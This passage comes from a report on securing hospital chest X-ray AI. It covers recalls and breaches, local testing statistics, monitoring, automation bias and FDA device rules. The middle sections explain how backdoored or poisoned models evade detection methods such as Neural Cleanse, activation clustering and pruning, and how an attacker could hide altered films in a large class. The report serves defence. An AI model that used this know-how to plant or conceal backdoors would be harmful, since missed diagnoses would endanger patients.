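GE HealthCare's Centricity Universal Viewer, which displays mammograms and other images, had a related fault in versions 7.0 to 7.0 SP2.0.1 (Iversen, 2026, *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall*). The FDA warned in its notice that login details "may be exposed on the local client workstation" (quoted in Radiology Business, *'Cybersecurity vulnerability' spurs FDA recall of GE HealthCare image viewers*). Someone who found them could manipulate data or make the system unavailable. Splitting the network into sections would help little, because the attacker would appear to be an authorised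 user.

Control of imaging data can also fail without an attacker. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge PACS* (2026) describes software that could show small preview images from one patient's study while a user had another patient's study open. The FDA attributes the fault to a change in the software's design. On 30 June, Merge Healthcare told customers to turn off automatic preview refresh until an update was available. The recall covered 53 units in the United States, Canada and the UK.

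The Merge fault was easy to notice because a radiologist might see that a preview did not match the patient. An equally serious fault in a model's score may leave nothing odd on the screen. If the model scores a film at 12% instead of 80%, the radiologist sees an ordinary number and a film lower on the list.

### Whether anyone has altered a model in clinical use

All the incidents above concern patient data or the systems that hold it. No one reported a poisoned or backdoored diagnostic model in any of them. The attack on a university's MONAI Label server came closer, but no one has reported that the hackers changed a model on it.

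Recorded incidents are a much better guide to leaks than to tampering. A leak of patient data usually leaves evidence that a hospital can find, such as a login from an unfamiliar place or a file on another company's server. The hospital can list the affected patients and, in many countries, must tell them. American hospitals must also report breaches to the federal health department, which publishes those involving 500 or more people. The Weill Cornell breach, with 516 patients, was just large enough to be published, while the Lake Burien incident, with 12, was far too small.

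News coverage is another source of bias. A Taiwanese website reported on the 12 patients at Lake Burien because the employee had used ChatGPT. Sending the same summaries to a personal email account would probably have received less coverage. The run of AI cases between July and November 2026 may therefore reflect more misuse, more monitoring by hospitals, or more interest from journalists.

A change in a model's behaviour doesn't produce a list of affected patients. Suppose the example hospital's model normally catches 24 of the 30 collapsed lungs in a month, and someone alters it so that it catches 21. An untouched model with a true detection rate of 80% would catch 21 or fewer about one month in eight, so even staff who were counting would have little reason to investigate. Most of the missed patients would still be diagnosed later, when a radiologist read the film, and nobody might connect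 the delay with the model.

Recalls also depend on someone noticing a fault. The FDA creates a record when a company begins to correct or remove a product, so its database cannot include faults that no company has found. A hospital that fine-tunes its own model may have no supplier watching for problems in that version.

Secrecy could hide further cases. *Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of security in healthcare, acknowledges that reporting delays and classified information may leave new threats underrepresented in its sources. The review uses Stuxnet as an example of hidden manipulation of a closed system. This malicious program damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant by manipulating the data going in and out of the plant's control system. Stuxnet shows that such sabotage is possible, but it is weak evidence about hospitals because few attackers have comparable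 resources or motives.

The less likely attacks on clinical models are to become public, the less a lack of confirmed cases would show. If each attack independently had a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 90% for one attack, 35% for ten, and less than one in 30,000 for a hundred. A lack of confirmed cases would then be good evidence against widespread attacks but poor evidence against a handful. If each attack had only a 1% chance of becoming public, even a hundred attacks would all stay hidden more than a third of the time.

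The 10% is an assumption, and nobody has the data to measure it. The chance is presumably higher for a file in a public library, which many people can download and examine, than for a label spreadsheet that one insider changed. The lack of reports is therefore more reassuring about popular public models than about tampering inside a single hospital.

The recorded cases suggest that the employee with one month to spare should start with the copies of patient data, the old export account and the staff who use outside AI tools, because those failures have happened repeatedly and most of the remedies are inexpensive. The employee could also make a replaced model file as noticeable as a data breach by having the scoring server check the model's hash every night and send an alert if it changes. Staff would then learn of the replacement the next morning.

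## What testing at the hospital can and cannot find

A nightly hash check can confirm that the example hospital is still running the same model. To check whether the model is accurate, someone has to compare its scores with the patients' eventual diagnoses.

### Setting up a fair test

*Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for radiology departments, starts with an offline test on the hospital's own past films, followed by a limited trial, full use and continued monitoring. The ACR's practice parameter covers similar steps. According to The ICE Community, it advises practices to test each tool locally before use and to keep an inventory that includes versions.

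The example hospital should write down the minimum acceptable result before anyone sees the scores. Its test films should come from the months after the training films, because the model will have to work on later patients. Some of those patients will have older films in the training set. The main result should leave them out, since the model may partly recognise them, but a separate result for them is useful because hospitals do see returning patients.

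The reference labels must not depend on the model. Radiologists who label the test films should not see its scores, and where possible they should use other evidence, such as a CT scan from the same day. The software that labelled the training films is a poor source of test labels, because the test would count the software's mistakes as correct.

Two radiologists are unlikely to have time to re-read 3,000 films. They could use the routine reports for most films and re-read a random sample of high-scoring and low-scoring ones. If they re-read only the films the model flagged, they would not find disease that both the model and the original report missed.

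Staff then break the results down by age, sex, ward and X-ray machine, and by whether the film shows a chest drain. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model scored well partly by recognising which hospital a film came from, and a model can use differences between wards in the same way. Intensive-care patients are sicker and usually have their films taken on portable machines, so a model that only recognised portable films would get a fairly good AUC. Staff can detect this by calculating the AUC separately for each machine.

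Next, the hospital does a silent run with the exact file it intends to use. This checks things an offline test cannot, such as whether scores arrive before the radiologist opens the film. It is also the hospital's last chance to collect a large set of reports that the model has not influenced.

### What 3,000 films can establish

Suppose the hospital defines a failure as an urgent film that the model puts in the bottom tenth of the reading list, and a month of 3,000 films contains none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a month is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 0.0998%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of cases, gives about the same bound.

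Even that excellent result is compatible with three failures a month. The evidence is weaker for a single disease. Only about 30 of the films show a collapsed lung, and no failures in 30 films gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate. The calculation assumes that the films represent those the model will later be used on and that they are independent, so ten films of one intensive-care patient should not count as ten separate tests.

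The bound does not apply to films with a trigger if the sample contains none. If a trigger occurs naturally on one film in 10,000, a month's sample has about a 26% chance of including at least one such film. Even then, a single wrong answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

Even without an attacker, a hospital cannot measure a model's accuracy precisely in a small group of patients. Suppose ten patients over 80 have a collapsed lung in one month and the model detects nine. Its measured sensitivity, the share of diseased films it detects, is 90%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 55.5% to 99.7% by the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities. The Wilson method, which usually gives narrower intervals, still gives 60% to 98%, so the model might detect nearly every collapsed lung in this group or miss four in ten.

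If the model detected 90 of 100 collapsed lungs, the Clopper-Pearson interval for its sensitivity would narrow to about 82% to 95%. Collecting 100 such films would take ten months of silent running. The hospital could instead search its archive for older cases, provided that none of those patients were in the training set. This would work for measuring sensitivity, but a test set with extra collapsed lungs cannot show how many false alarms radiologists will get in an ordinary week.

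### Reconstructing a trigger

To find a backdoor without knowing its trigger, researchers look for traces the backdoor leaves in the model. A well-known method, Neural Cleanse, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible answer, it searches for the smallest change that would make the model give that answer on every clean image. Making the model label every film "normal" should require a large change, but a small square is enough if the model has a backdoor that produces that answer whenever the square is present.

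The software then checks whether the change for one answer is unusually small:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the sizes from their median. An index above 2 suggests a backdoor. The search needs the model's weights and some clean images, but not the training data, so a hospital could try it on a downloaded classifier.

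This version of the test can never flag a classifier that has only two answers, such as urgent and non-urgent. Both sizes are equally far from the median, so the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67.

Neural Cleanse also cannot run directly on a model that produces only embeddings, such as MedImageInsight. *BadEncoder* (2021) describes a backdoor in this kind of model, tested on everyday images. The researchers built classifiers on the embeddings and ran Neural Cleanse on the classifiers. Every index stayed below 2, even though the classifiers had inherited the backdoor.

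The method has also failed on medical images. *FIBA* (2021) planted backdoors in models for skin photographs, CT scans and endoscopy images by changing the frequencies in an image, which alters its fine texture. The index again stayed below 2. *Federated Learning Backdoor Attack Based on Frequency Domain Injection* explains that this kind of trigger is hard to find because it spreads faint noise over the whole image, so the reconstructed trigger is large and looks harmless. The *FIBA* attack also got past STRIP, the test that ENISA recommends.

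Even so, trigger reconstruction has a better record than some alternatives. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, spent several years paying teams to find backdoors in models they had not seen. In the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights was faster and needed no images. It worked best on small models when the teams had reference models for comparison, but was much less effective on large ones.

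Someone still has to interpret a reconstructed trigger. One TrojAI team recovered triggers from an image model with 16 planted behaviours and used an image generator to make them easier to recognise. The team then surveyed 100 people, who tried to choose the correct description of each trigger from eight options. For a small picture of a clownfish, 92% chose correctly. Only 5% did so for an elephant-skin texture applied to the whole image, below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

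Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that models learn by accident and that an attacker could exploit like planted ones. On a chest model, the search might produce something resembling a chest drain. The hospital could not tell from that alone whether anyone had planted the shortcut, but it would have to correct the model either way.

### Inspecting activations

When a model processes a film, each of its internal units produces a number called an activation. The model may label films with a trigger "normal" for a different reason than it does healthy films, and their activations can differ as a result. For each label, activation clustering splits the training films into two groups by their activations and flags the smaller group if it is small enough. A related method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the activations vary most and ranks films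 by how far they lie along it.

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested both methods on chest X-rays from a public dataset, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. Tamang added a white square, the backdoor trigger, to the corner of 1%, 5% or 10% of the 4,708 training X-rays. At each percentage, activation clustering found at least 99.5% of the altered X-rays on average. It flagged none when the dataset was clean.

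The same software failed in one test on everyday photographs, where 10% of the training images contained the trigger and the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time. Clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of five runs, and spectral signatures did only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.545. Combining the methods did not help, because both had failed.

Tamang attributes the clustering failure to a limit meant to avoid false alarms. The software ignores the smaller group if it makes up more than 35% of a class. The dataset has ten classes of 5,000 images, so when 5,000 altered images were added to one class, they made up half of it. At the 5% level, the altered images made up a third of the class, just under the limit, and clustering found 96% of them.

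The example hospital could run into this limit with a rare finding such as collapsed lung, for which it has only about 200 films. If someone put a trigger on 200 other films and labelled them "collapsed lung", the altered films would make up half of that class and the software would miss them. An attacker who wanted to hide disease would instead add films to the large "normal" class, where the altered films might be too small a share to detect. The 25 altered films in the earlier example would make up less than 1% of the normal films in a set of 5,000, and Tamang did not test attacks that small.

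Activation clustering needs the weights and the whole training set, including any altered films. The example hospital has both for its local fine-tuning, so it could run the check there. It usually cannot do the same for the downloaded base model, because it does not have the supplier's training films.

### Heat maps, pruning and retraining

In *Explainability Matters* (2021), heat maps of the image areas that influenced a chest X-ray model's answers shifted towards the breastbone when the film contained a trigger there. A radiologist might find that odd, but would be less suspicious if the trigger lay over the lungs, a case the researchers did not test.

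The choice of heat map also matters. Nikulins and colleagues tried three methods on the brain scans whose black backgrounds they had altered. Two highlighted other parts of the image, while the third, a simple saliency map, showed that the model was using the background. The saliency map also partly highlighted the background in one scan without the trigger. One scan is weak evidence, but it suggests that saliency maps might help with a hospital's own films, which would normally contain no trigger.

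Pruning is meant to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. Software runs clean films through the model, finds the units that hardly respond, and deletes them because they may respond only to the trigger. The hospital needs the model's weights and a set of clean films, which must be labelled if it then retrains the model to restore its accuracy. The *FIBA* backdoor also resisted pruning.

*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) compared pruning with retraining on models that outline objects in images. Retraining on clean data could suppress the backdoors, but pruning left the attacks about as successful as before, however many units the researchers removed. Retraining had failed, though, against BadBone, the backdoor that activates after prompt learning. Yang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse also failed against it, and that two other removal methods could not stop the attack without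 making the model less useful.

| Method | Access to the model | Films needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | Weights | Some clean films |
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | Weights and activations | The full training set |
| Heat maps | Usually weights | Ideally a film with the trigger |
| Pruning | Weights | Clean films |
| Retraining | Weights | Clean, labelled films |

A hospital that uses a model only through an interface can run few of these checks itself and has to ask the supplier to do the rest.

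According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), reconstructing a trigger can fail when it is large, spread out or different for each image, and attackers can design backdoors to survive pruning. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty while keeping the model's normal performance. If a scan finds something suspicious, the example hospital should discard the model. A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model from an unknown source is safe, so the hospital should still prefer a model with a documented history and a valid signature.

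### Monitoring the model in use

Once the model is in use, the hospital will not immediately know which of the model's answers were right. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (2026) suggests checking in the meantime whether the films and scores remain stable and whether the model's predictions drift from those it made at launch. Staff set thresholds for alerts and, when an alert occurs, look for the cause, which may be the model or a fault in the systems that feed it. They can use measures of the model's uncertainty to decide which films to review first.

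Suppose the share of the example hospital's films that score above 0.5 rises from its normal 12% to 18%. At about 100 films a day, the average daily count would rise from 12 to 18. Chance alone would often produce 18 at the normal rate, and a common rule, which raises an alert at three standard deviations above the normal average, would require 22, so the daily count usually would not set off an alert. Over a week of 700 films, the average count would rise from 84 to 126, which is above the weekly alert level of 110.

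A new X-ray machine that makes films slightly darker could cause that rise, and so could a flu outbreak or a new trauma unit. An attacker who replaced the model or altered its input might cause the same rise. A new machine can also have the same effect as a trigger. If it prints a letter in the corner of each film, and the model associates that letter with healthy patients, sick patients' scores will fall only on films from that machine.

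The hospital could help tell these causes apart by having the server score the same 200 stored films every night. If their scores change, someone has changed the model or the software around it. This test can catch a change to the software that shrinks the images, which a hash check on the weights would miss. If the scores stay the same, the cause lies in the new films. A shift that affects only one machine and begins the day an engineer services it is probably technical. If scores rise on every machine and radiologists also report more disease, the mix of patients has probably changed.

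If an intruder alters films on their way to the server, the result could still look like the work of a badly adjusted X-ray machine. Comparing a few images stored on the machine with the copies the server received would show which is the cause. A chart of weekly totals would not reveal an attack on five patients a month, because five films are only 0.17% of the month's 3,000.

### How many hospitals test their models

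The best-known figures come from a 2025 study in *Health Affairs* by Paige Nong and colleagues, based on a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that 2,425 hospitals answered and about 65% used predictive models, mostly to estimate patients' risks. Of the hospitals using them, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias.

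*Moving beyond the benchmarks* wrongly describes all 2,425 hospitals surveyed as users of predictive models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* discusses the hospitals that use them. On that basis, only about 40% of those surveyed both used a model and tested its accuracy.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same survey and its 2024 successor. In 2023, 80% of hospitals using predictive AI had tested at least some models for accuracy, but only 63% had tested most or all. The 61% in *Health Affairs* therefore probably refers to hospitals that tested most or all of their models.

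*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports lower figures from the 2024 survey for a wider group of users, including hospitals whose models were not connected to the electronic record. In this group, 46.7% tested most of their models for accuracy and bias and also monitored them, while 32.6% did none of these for most models.

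The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports on a 2022 imaging survey in which 44% of 491 respondents said they used AI on medical images.

| Survey year and source | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, imaging tools, The Pew Charitable Trusts | 26% all tools, 18% some | Not reported | 31% at set intervals, 34% periodically or when problems arose |
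| 2023, McDill | 61% | 44% | Not asked |
| 2024, Chang and colleagues | 71% most or all, 11% some or few | 57% most or all, 17% some or few | 58% most or all, 20% some or few |
| 2024, Everson and colleagues | 65.6% most or all | 52.9% most or all | 53.3% most or all |

The 2022 row covers only hospitals that used FDA-cleared tools, and "tested" in that row means the hospital ran a tool on sample images from its own patients. Another 24% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had done this. The other rows cover predictive models of all kinds, so they are a poor guide to radiology.

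These surveys may overstate how much hospitals test their models. Only about half of the hospitals invited in 2024 answered, and nobody checked the answers. A hospital that tried a model on fifty old cases and one that ran it for a year without showing clinicians its output could both report that they had tested it. None of the published results cover tests for backdoors.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), the newest survey, reports that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret images in 2025, but gives no figures on local testing. About half of the hospitals with AI said they had developed some of it themselves. Richwine and colleagues think this mostly means modifying commercial models, for example by writing prompts, so the figure does not show how many hospitals fine-tune.

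### What a radiologist will catch

A radiologist who reads an X-ray without seeing the model's answer can catch a backdoor's effect without knowing that the backdoor exists. If the trigger makes the model label a collapsed lung "normal", the lung still looks collapsed on the X-ray. This protection weakens when the radiologist sees the model's answer first.

The best-known evidence is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Radiologists are probably less likely to accept a wrong score when a chest film shows an obvious collapsed lung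 than when a breast grade is borderline, but the example hospital should not count on its junior staff to overrule a wrong score.

Radiologists do not always see the AI's result in time for it to influence their report. Antonopoulos, writing for RSNA's daily bulletin, describes a large study of AI in clinical radiology in which only one in five results was available before the radiologist reported. The radiologists surveyed most often valued AI for saving time and protecting them from diagnostic errors. A result that arrives after the report can still prompt a second look, but it cannot help decide which scans to read first.

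In 2022, 48% of hospitals using FDA-cleared imaging AI told The Pew Charitable Trusts that they used it to reorder the list of films waiting to be read. This use carries risk even though a radiologist eventually reads every film, because that review cannot undo a delay. A place near the bottom of the list may also suggest to the radiologist that the film is normal, even if the score is hidden.

Suppose 60 films are waiting and one radiologist reads 20 an hour. The film at the bottom waits about three hours, or longer if new films with higher scores keep arriving. The hospital could set a maximum wait, for example by moving any film to the top after an hour. This would interrupt the radiologist with some healthy patients' films, but it would limit the delay from a wrong score, whether the error came from a backdoor, a bad label or a new X-ray machine. For this to work, the rule would have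 to run outside the model, where the server's account could not change it.

The hospital would also need to record delays, because radiologists who find a collapsed lung have no reason to look up how long the film waited. For every urgent finding, the reading-list software could save the model's score, the film's place in the list and the time until someone opened it. A monthly review of the longest waits would take perhaps an hour and would include the patients whose urgent films the model had wrongly given low priority.

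## United States rules for a hospital that changes a model

Two federal laws matter most to an American hospital that fine-tunes a chest X-ray model. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices, and the FDA enforces it. HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law, covers patient data, and the Office for Civil Rights (OCR) in the federal health department enforces it. Device law puts most duties on the manufacturer, so a hospital needs to know whether changing a model makes the hospital a manufacturer. HIPAA applies to the hospital's X-rays and reports regardless of who made the model.

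### When chest X-ray software is a medical device

Software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease, unless Congress has excluded it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the exclusions made in 2016, which include software for running a hospital, software for storing or displaying data, and some software that gives clinicians recommendations whose basis they can check themselves (decision support). The decision support exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images. A hospital that sorts its reading list by a model's estimate of disease is therefore using a device, while one that sorts it by arrival time is not.

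The same model weights can be a research tool or part of a medical device, depending on how they are used. Microsoft says MedImageInsight is not intended for clinical use as supplied, so a hospital that uses it on patients gives it a medical purpose that Microsoft did not intend.

Most AI devices are in the FDA's middle risk class. Their makers usually get clearance through the 510(k) process by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service, and radiology was one of the largest fields. None appeared to use generative AI, so a hospital that wanted to fine-tune a report generator such as CXRReportGen would have had no cleared product of that kind to start from.

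### When a manufacturer updates its cleared model

The law is clearest when the manufacturer of a cleared product changes it. FDA clearance covers the product as it was when cleared, so the manufacturer generally needs a new submission for a significant change. This requirement suits an X-ray machine better than a model that the manufacturer hopes to retrain every few months.

In 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The company describes future changes in the plan, which the FDA reviews along with the product. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission.

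The statute allows these plans, and the FDA's final guidance of August 2025 recommends what to put in them. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a plan lists the changes, sets out how the company will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks separately and together. The company must follow the plan exactly. If it doesn't, the FDA can treat the product as adulterated or misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell.

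A plan can cover changes for a particular site or patient, as well as global changes that go to every customer. The product must keep its intended use, and the company must make the change under its own quality system, the procedures it uses to control design and testing. A plan might let a company retrain its collapsed-lung detector on one hospital's intensive-care films. It would not let the company add a new diagnosis or the hospital's data scientist retrain the model independently.

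Local testing could be the hardest part of such a plan. Suppose the plan requires the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity on local films to stay above 80%. The example hospital sees 30 collapsed lungs in a month, and the retrained model would have to detect at least 29 of them, because detecting 28 gives a lower limit of about 78%. The company would probably have to collect films for several months. The guidance also recommends test films from several sites, kept separate from the training data, which would help show whether local training had made the model worse elsewhere.

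Brown and Szewczyk advise companies to talk to the FDA early if they want automatic or local adaptation, which suggests they expect more questions about these plans than about ordinary updates. A plan also helps hospitals track versions, because the company should tell users what has changed and must assign a new device identifier when it creates a new version or model.

### Section 524B and the February 2026 guidance

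Section 524B of the device law sets security requirements for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. A chest X-ray product on a networked server would normally qualify.

A company that asks the FDA to authorise a cyber device must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. It must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. It must also provide a software bill of materials, including commercial and open-source components.

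RAPS's *FDA replaces cybersecurity guidance*, which covers the FDA's 2025 guidance, explains that the software bill of materials tracks where components came from. But the statute does not mention training data, so a company could submit a complete bill of materials without naming any dataset. A hospital that wants to know where the training X-rays came from has to ask separately.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends how to meet these requirements. The FDA issued it on 3 February 2026, the day after new quality rules based on the international standard ISO 13485 took effect. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the FDA used a procedure reserved for minor policy changes and technical clarifications. A company that already followed the June 2025 version should therefore have had little new to do.

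The guidance treats a device as part of a larger system that includes the hospital's network and the servers that supply updates. It calls security a responsibility shared by manufacturers, hospitals and others, and gives delayed diagnosis as an example of harm from an attack.

A hospital that submits nothing to the FDA has no duty under Section 524B, since the section applies to people who make submissions. The guidance also covers devices that need no submission, but it is not binding. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation unless the text cites a specific legal requirement.

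The guidance separates changes that may affect security from those that probably will not. Fine-tuned weights may leave a product's network connections unchanged, but a new feature that loads adapters from any address would give an attacker another way into the product.

### The draft guidance on AI and the AAMI threat list

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published in January 2025, is draft advice on what companies should submit for AI products. It covers data management, testing, monitoring and security, and includes an example of a model card, a short standard description of a model. The FDA also wants evidence on whether patients of different races, sexes and ages benefit similarly from a device. A manufacturer that followed this advice would need to know more about its training data than a software list shows.

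Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* lists the draft's threats and recommended controls separately. The table pairs each threat with a control that would help against it.

| Threat in the draft | Example for a chest X-ray model | A relevant control |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone changes labels before training | Hashes of the training data |
| Model inversion or theft | Someone uses the weights to learn about patients | Differential privacy |
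| Model evasion | Faint changes to a film hide a collapsed lung | Input checks and training on altered films |
| Data leakage | Patient data escapes through the model or its files | Access controls |
| Exploiting overfitting | An attacker exploits a model that fits its training films too closely | Anomaly detection |
| Manipulating bias | Altered data makes the model miss disease in one group | Data validation |
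| Performance drift | Accuracy falls as the incoming films change | Continuous monitoring |

The controls take very different amounts of work. The example hospital could hash its films and its spreadsheet of labels in an afternoon, but it would have to retrain the model to add differential privacy.

The draft is marked "Not for Implementation". In its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the FDA put the final version on its B-list, which is for documents it publishes if resources permit. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA moved the final version up to its top priorities for fiscal 2027. So the document was still a draft in early October 2026. The FDA took comments on its priorities until 30 November and aims to finish the document by the end of the fiscal year in September 2027.

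A related document, CR515:2025, comes from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes technical standards for medical devices. It describes 15 types of threat to devices that use machine learning, covering a model's life from training to use. Hogan Lovells gives these examples:

- poisoning of training data or of the model itself, including backdoors
- altered inputs that cause wrong answers
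- model inversion and membership inference
- tampering with the model's output
- compromised machine-learning libraries or other outside components

CR515 adds AI threats to SW96, AAMI's standard for managing security risks in devices. A manufacturer works out how each threat could reach its product, judges how badly it could hurt a patient, and chooses protections for each stage of the product's life. Membership inference may not change anyone's diagnosis, so a manufacturer that ranks threats only by physical harm could overlook a serious privacy problem.

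The FDA has recognised CR515, so companies can cite it in their submissions, but they do not have to use it. A hospital could also use the list before fine-tuning. For the threat of output tampering, for example, it would ask who can change a score between the model's server and the reading list.

Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI devices since these documents appeared. Reviewers ask about control of training data, poisoning and access to personal data, sometimes even for products whose only connection is a USB port. This is one law firm's account of its clients' experience. The firm gives no counts, and it sells advice on answering such questions. The account is still plausible because the FDA tells companies in the draft to address these subjects. The draft is not binding, but a company that wants clearance has a strong reason to answer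 the reviewers' questions.

### When a hospital alters a cleared product

Suppose the example hospital buys a cleared collapsed-lung detector, gets access to its weights and fine-tunes them. The manufacturer's clearance covers the version the FDA reviewed. The manufacturer has not tested the hospital's version and may not know it exists.

The FDA's quality rules define a remanufacturer as anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use. The definition does not exclude hospitals. Since 2000 the FDA has expected hospitals that reprocess single-use devices to meet the requirements for manufacturers. Fine-tuning is meant to change a model's performance, so the definition could plausibly apply to a hospital that does it.

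The definition leaves open what counts as a significant change. Choosing a score threshold from a range the manufacturer provides is ordinary use. Retraining every weight is much harder to call ordinary use, and adding a small adapter could change the model's answers just as much. The FDA's 2024 guidance on remanufacturing is mainly about maintenance and repair, so it offers limited help with these cases.

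Licensed practitioners who make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice do not have to register with the FDA as manufacturers. This also exempts them from the 510(k) requirement, which applies only to people who must register. A radiologist who adjusts a tool for personal use fits this description fairly well. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a hospital whose IT department runs an altered model on every chest film, because it mentions practitioners, not hospitals.

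The safest course is for the hospital to ask the manufacturer to do the local training under a change control plan. If the manufacturer has no such plan, the hospital can leave the product unchanged and send the manufacturer examples of the product's errors. A hospital that does the training itself should get legal advice on its regulatory status and should not describe its version as FDA-cleared. It would also have to monitor anything it added for security flaws, since the manufacturer's bill of materials would not list those components.

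Hospitals must tell the FDA and the manufacturer if a device may have contributed to a patient's death, and must normally tell the manufacturer if it may have contributed to a serious injury. A hospital that has altered a model would have to work out whether its change contributed, which is difficult without the original weights for comparison.

### When a hospital builds a tool from a research model

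The example hospital fine-tuned research weights, rather than a cleared product, for use on its own patients. The resulting model meets the definition of a device because the definition depends on the software's intended use, not on whether it is sold. People disagree about which duties this places on the hospital.

The 510(k) requirement concerns devices that enter commercial distribution. A hospital can argue that it distributes nothing when its own staff use a tool on site, and it may also rely on the practitioners' exemption. But the definition of a device does not exclude models made in-house, and such a model can miss a collapsed lung as easily as a purchased one. The hospital's position would be weaker if it gave the model to another hospital, because it could no longer say that it made the tool only for its own patients.

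Other federal rules fill only part of this gap. Companies that sell certified electronic health records must disclose the purpose, logic and data inputs of the AI tools they supply with them. HIT Consultant (2025) notes that this rule does not cover tools that hospitals build themselves, and that OCR enforces rules against discrimination by algorithms in federally funded health programmes. OCR could therefore question a hospital whose model gives one racial group more false alarms, even if the FDA never reviewed the model.

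In a 2026 opinion article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Scott Gottlieb argued that Congress should write a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. Gottlieb led the FDA from 2017 to 2019 and is now at the American Enterprise Institute. His framework would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. Three experts told the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) that they supported the plan (*Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*).

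The strongest argument for such a framework is that a hospital may need to retrain its model when it buys a new X-ray machine, while the FDA's usual process reviews a product at one point in time. The number of submissions would also be a problem. If 500 hospitals each submitted one model a year, the FDA would receive 1,500 submissions in three years, more than the roughly 1,450 AI devices it has authorised since 1995.

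UC Health, which runs six academic medical centres in California, put forward a similar idea in a letter to the federal health department in February 2026. The letter, *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes*, proposes "sandboxes" in which organisations try out new products under supervision and adjusted rules. UC Health would benefit from more freedom to use its own tools, but it also has direct experience of the problem.

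Gottlieb had already criticised the FDA's approach in a 2025 article about decision support built into electronic records. Craven's *Gottlieb* (2025) reports the argument that the FDA's view of some tools could conflict with what Congress intended in 2016. The American Enterprise Institute warns in its summary, *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, that classifying these tools as devices could keep them out of records systems altogether.

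This earlier argument is of little use to the example hospital because it concerns software that combines information from a patient's record. Congress kept image analysis out of the decision support exclusion, so a chest X-ray classifier would still be a device even if the FDA accepted everything Gottlieb wrote in 2025. A hospital that wants its classifier treated differently needs a change in the law, as recognised in the 2026 proposal.

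The Reason Foundation, which campaigns for less regulation, argues in its *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* that hospitals cannot predict when a decision support tool becomes a device or who must then validate it, maintain it and report harm. This uncertainty can keep a careful hospital from using a good model without stopping a careless hospital from doing so.

Supporters of ordinary device rules can cite the 2024 survey, in which many hospitals reported little testing. The FDA's process requires someone outside the organisation to examine the evidence before patients depend on the product. It also requires manufacturers to report serious harm so other users can learn of a fault, whereas a hospital with its own model may have no other users to warn it.

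An October 2025 report in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* recommended expanding the FDA's oversight, according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight*. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that a senator released draft legislation in October 2026 that would give the FDA new powers over AI. Others think the FDA's existing powers are enough. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA can exempt middle-risk devices from 510(k) review and has considered doing so for several types of radiology AI.

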